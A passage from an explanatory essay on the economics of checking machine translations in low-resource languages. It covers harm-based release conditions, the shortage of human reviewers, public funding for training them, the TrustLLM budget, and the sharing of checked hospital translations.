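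Release conditions deal with the text that reviewers don't get to. The health department's letter in effect sets such conditions, with review before use for critical text, review afterwards in an emergency, and a warning on everything else. Because the conditions depend on the possible harm, nobody has to estimate an error rate for every language first. A warning alone does little for patients who can't read the English original, because it doesn't show which sentences might be wrong.

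Wikipedia also limits how much machine text users can leave unedited when they publish. Software can easily enforce this limit, but only by counting edits, whether or not they correct anything.

More time and stricter conditions will not increase the number of reviewers. Companies could hire more reviewers for Kiswahili or Tamil. For languages in which very few people are qualified, someone has to pay to train reviewers first. A single hospital or AI company has little reason to pay for training that would benefit all the others, so public funding makes more sense for these languages.

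Some of that money has so far gone into models. Miðeind reports that TrustLLM, a three-year European project to build a language model for Germanic languages, has a budget of €7 million, of which Miðeind and the University of Iceland share about a fifth. At a hypothetical wage of €30 an hour, that €1.4 million would pay eight or nine full-time reviewers for the three years. The model may still be the better use of the money, since it can reduce errors in text that no reviewer would have read. But someone has to check whether it does so in Icelandic, and the project's budget could reasonably include their pay.

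Sharing checked translations would also help, and could start at once. If 50 hospitals each pay a translator to check a leaflet about the same operation, they pay for the same work 50 times. A public collection of checked translations would let them pay once, and the savings per patient would be largest in the languages with the fewest readers. Someone would still have to check letters about individual patients one at a time.
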